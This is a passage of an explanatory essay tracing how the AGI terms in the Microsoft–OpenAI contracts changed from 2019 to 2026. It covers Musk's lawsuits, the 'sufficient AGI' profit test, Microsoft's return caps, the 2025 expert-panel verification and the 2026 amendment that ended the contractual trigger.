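No judge ruled on this reasoning. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024). He gave no explanation.

He filed a second suit in federal court that August, and it went to trial in 2026. The jury considered whether OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. According to The Information, Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

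On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. The jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Daily Journal reported that Microsoft was "not liable as well", presumably because the claim against it could not stand once the claims against OpenAI had failed.

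Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on what counts as AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. An appeal would mainly concern when Musk should have sued, so it would be unlikely to produce such a ruling either.

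## How later agreements changed the AGI terms

Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021 and 2023, and the companies revised their contract each time. Little is public about how the 2021 revision affected the AGI terms. In 2023, when Microsoft committed another $10 billion, the companies reportedly added a second test for AGI, based on profit. In October 2025 they agreed that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models after AGI, and that outside experts would check any claim to have reached it. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would not depend on OpenAI's technical progress.

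Nadella was worried about depending on OpenAI before the 2023 investment. In an internal email from April 2022, disclosed at Musk's trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had sold personal computers that ran on Microsoft's operating system, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of its core development to OpenAI. This increased the risk from the AGI exception, because Microsoft could lose access to technology it was no longer building itself.

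### The profit test of 2023

In December 2024 The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, the 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits, about $100 billion, owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Wired later reported that the contract's term for this was "sufficient AGI".

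The $100 billion test was about what OpenAI's systems could earn, and OpenAI was still losing money. To apply it, someone would have had to forecast sales, costs and competition, perhaps years ahead, even though a dollar figure looks easier to check than the Charter's definition. The reports also give no time limit, so it is unclear whether a system that made $5 billion a year for twenty years would have counted.

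The test could also give odd results as a measure of intelligence. A modest but very popular assistant might pass it, while a system that outperformed people at most jobs might fail because competitors with similar systems could push prices down until nobody made much profit. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, since it meant OpenAI could not claim sufficient AGI until its technology could earn enough to pay them in full.

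### How Microsoft's return limits add up

Microsoft's returns were reportedly limited to $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment, in addition to the $20 billion limit from 2019, for a total of $92 billion. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, including $1 billion in 2019 and about $10 billion in 2023, so the 2021 investment must have been about $2 billion. The limits on the two later investments were therefore about six times the amount invested, down from 20 times in 2019.

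The total came up at the trial in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo from Brad Smith to Microsoft's board. The $92 billion in the memo is exactly the sum of the three limits, so it was probably the most Microsoft could receive rather than a forecast. GeekWire described it as a projected return, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a target. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

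The $92 billion was Microsoft's share alone, while the $100 billion covered all of OpenAI's earliest investors. The two figures are roughly consistent. The other limited partners had apparently contributed less than $180 million in 2019, so a cap of 100 times their money would have limited them to less than $18 billion, putting the total between $92 billion and $110 billion. The figure of more than $250 billion that OpenAI's witness gave for the partnership's overall cap presumably includes later investors.

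Neither number was necessarily fixed. According to GeekWire, a footnote in Smith's memo showed an increase of 20% a year starting in 2025. Microsoft's limit alone would have been about $110 billion after one increase and about $191 billion after four. If the contract tied sufficient AGI to the investors' maximum returns rather than a fixed sum, the test would have become harder to pass each year.

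### One test or two

The Information's wording suggests that the profit test replaced the Charter's definition, but Wired reported that the contract contained both. OpenAI's board could still, on its own, declare AGI under the Charter's definition. Sufficient AGI was a separate threshold, and Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had passed it.

Wired's account is more likely to be right. The Information itself reported in 2025 that a board decision could still end Microsoft's access, which would make little sense if profit were the only test. The investor documents may have mentioned only the profit test because only that test affected when investors would be paid.

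It is less clear what Microsoft would have lost under each test. Perhaps a board declaration would have kept the AGI system from Microsoft, while reaching sufficient AGI would have ended its remaining rights. Or perhaps OpenAI had to pass both tests before it could cut Microsoft off completely. On either reading, Microsoft was better protected than in 2019, because the board could no longer end the whole relationship on its own judgment.

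### The bar on Microsoft building AGI itself

When Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business, the company had already agreed not to pursue AGI on its own, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The agreement also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

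The old bar on Microsoft pursuing AGI seems to have been broad, judging by how the companies announced its end in 2025. They said Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with third parties, and they dealt separately with AGI based on OpenAI's technology. Wired, however, described the bar as applying to AGI built with OpenAI's intellectual property, which might be narrower.

The bar made the AGI clause much harsher for Microsoft. If OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft could have lost access to the best technology available after being forbidden to develop a replacement. The bar would also have stopped Microsoft from training a licensed model further until it became AGI, which the 2019 licence may have allowed.

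### The dispute of 2024 and 2025

The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop the AGI provision so that Microsoft would keep investing. The provision gave OpenAI some leverage over Microsoft, but it also gave Microsoft a reason not to invest more, since Microsoft might lose the technology it had paid for if OpenAI succeeded. Altman told a New York Times conference that week that OpenAI had not expected to become a product company or to need so much capital. If it had known, he said, "we would have picked a different structure."

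In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella said it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to announce that they had reached AGI, and suggested watching for economic growth of 10% a year instead. That is a reasonable objection to letting a company judge its own progress. But Nadella was hardly impartial, and growth of 10% might come long after a system met the Charter's definition.

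In June 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had prepared, but not released, a paper that ranked AI systems by five levels of capability. According to Wired's unnamed sources, the paper could have complicated a later declaration of AGI. If it had placed OpenAI's models at the time on a low level, for example, Microsoft could have cited it to dispute a declaration made a year later. The sources' explanation is plausible but not established, because companies drop papers for many reasons and OpenAI had already discussed a five-level scale in 2024.

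Microsoft had a strong position in these talks because OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure its for-profit company. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, but it might then have faced a long lawsuit with its largest investor and main computing supplier. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that the companies settled because both could have lost from a longer negotiation.

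### October 2025

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft would hold about 27% of it, worth roughly $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). The conversion also removed the limits on Microsoft's returns, according to GeekWire.

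OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration, which protected Microsoft against a premature one. The companies did not announce who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see or how long it would have. Nothing in the announcement allows the panel to find that OpenAI has reached AGI if OpenAI delays declaring it.

The agreement treated Microsoft's rights to models and products differently from its rights to research:

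- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's research IP, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

The 2019 licence covered only pre-AGI technology, but the 2025 rule for models let Microsoft use an AGI that OpenAI had built. OpenAI listed this among the changes, so 2025 is a better date for Microsoft's post-AGI rights than 2023, the date given in one trial report.

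Summaries of the deal often blur the separate rules on models and research. Willison, for example, dates the apparent end of the clause to April 2026 and quotes the rule on research but not the one on models. But since October 2025, AGI would no longer have ended Microsoft's right to use the models. Giving 2032 as the end date for all of Microsoft's rights is also wrong, because the research rights would end in 2030 at the latest.

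Research IP also covers less than its name suggests. It excludes a model's architecture and weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning it (adapting a trained model to particular uses), so Microsoft would keep its rights to all of these after AGI. It does include models that OpenAI built only for research or for its own staff. If OpenAI developed an AGI, had it verified in 2027 and used it only internally, Microsoft would have no claim to it unless OpenAI turned it into a product. OpenAI therefore recovered some of the freedom it had in 2019 to keep a technology to itself.

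Verification would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through an API, and OpenAI's obligation to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue. OpenAI therefore still had a large financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to want a panel that was hard to convince.

Microsoft was now free to develop AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models below certain computing thresholds, which were well above the scale of the leading models of the time. Goldman and Kahn report that Suleyman announced a new "superintelligence" team nine days later. He acknowledged that Microsoft would need several years to become fully self-sufficient.

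### February and April 2026

OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon on 27 February 2026. In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI, along with the process for determining it, "remains the same". The companies were comparing the terms with those of October 2025 and did not repeat the definition, so the statement does not prove that the 2019 definition had survived. Unless the contract contained a fixed dollar figure, the profit test would have needed adjusting after October, because Microsoft no longer had a maximum return to measure it by.

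Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the terms. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. These payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms.

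The announcement does not mention AGI. Under its terms, AGI could no longer stop OpenAI's payments before 2030, and Microsoft no longer had an exclusive licence for AGI to end. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and he noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. This was a sensible inference, but the announcement does not mention research IP, so the October rule that ended Microsoft's research rights once AGI was verified could have remained in force.

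Brockman later closed most of this gap. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. TechTrenches quotes him as saying "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". A remark at a press briefing is weaker evidence than the amended contract would be, but Brockman is OpenAI's president and was answering a question about this point.

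The companies may not have amended their agreement after April. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on 28 July that they had revised their partnership "again", but the main change he described, Microsoft's loss of exclusive access, was already in the April announcement. His article is probably a late account of the same deal.

### Why the terms changed

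Money and bargaining power explain the changes better than doubts about the definition do. If the vague definition had been the main problem, the companies would probably have replaced it with a precise one. In 2023 they added a more measurable test, but it was based on whether investors could be repaid, and OpenAI's board apparently kept its power to apply the old definition. In October 2025 they brought in a panel and reduced what depended on its decision, but they didn't publish a new definition.

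Each revision also came when one company needed something from the other. In 2023 OpenAI needed $10 billion, and Microsoft got a test it could help decide. In 2025 OpenAI needed support for its restructuring, and Microsoft got rights to post-AGI models. By April 2026 OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers and was preparing to go public, so it had much to gain from ending Microsoft's exclusivity and limiting its own payments to Microsoft.

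The reported size of the payment cap helps explain why OpenAI would give up the AGI trigger. The Information reported a cap of $38 billion and estimated that the new terms would save OpenAI about $97 billion by 2030, according to Fahrutdinov. Reuters could not verify the report. If the saving is measured against payments without a cap, OpenAI would otherwise have paid about $135 billion. Declaring AGI might have saved it even more, but only if the panel agreed and Microsoft did not successfully challenge the decision. The cap gave OpenAI much of the benefit without that risk, and Microsoft no longer had to worry that OpenAI's payments would stop early.

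Doubts about the definition of AGI still gave both companies a reason to settle, because they made the outcome of a declaration hard to predict. These doubts probably mattered more as OpenAI's models improved and a declaration became more likely.

The board's sole authority to decide what counts as AGI weakened in 2023, when Microsoft gained a say over "sufficient AGI". The limit on Microsoft's profits ended in 2025. The separation between AGI and commercial technology lasted longer in some form. It covered the AGI system itself until October 2025, and then only research methods, exclusivity and payments. Microsoft's position as OpenAI's main cloud provider outlasted all three, although it is no longer exclusive.

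| Agreement | Who decides | Test for AGI | What Microsoft would lose at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to later accounts | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Commercial rights to the AGI; it probably kept earlier models |
| 2023 (reported) | The board for AGI; OpenAI with Microsoft's approval for sufficient AGI | The 2019 definition, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Access to AGI; the exact effect of each test is unclear |
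| October 2025 | OpenAI declares and an expert panel verifies | A contractual definition that the companies did not publish | Research IP, exclusivity and revenue share; it kept models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody, according to Brockman | None, according to Brockman | Apparently nothing; the licence runs through 2032 and revenue share through 2030, up to a cap |
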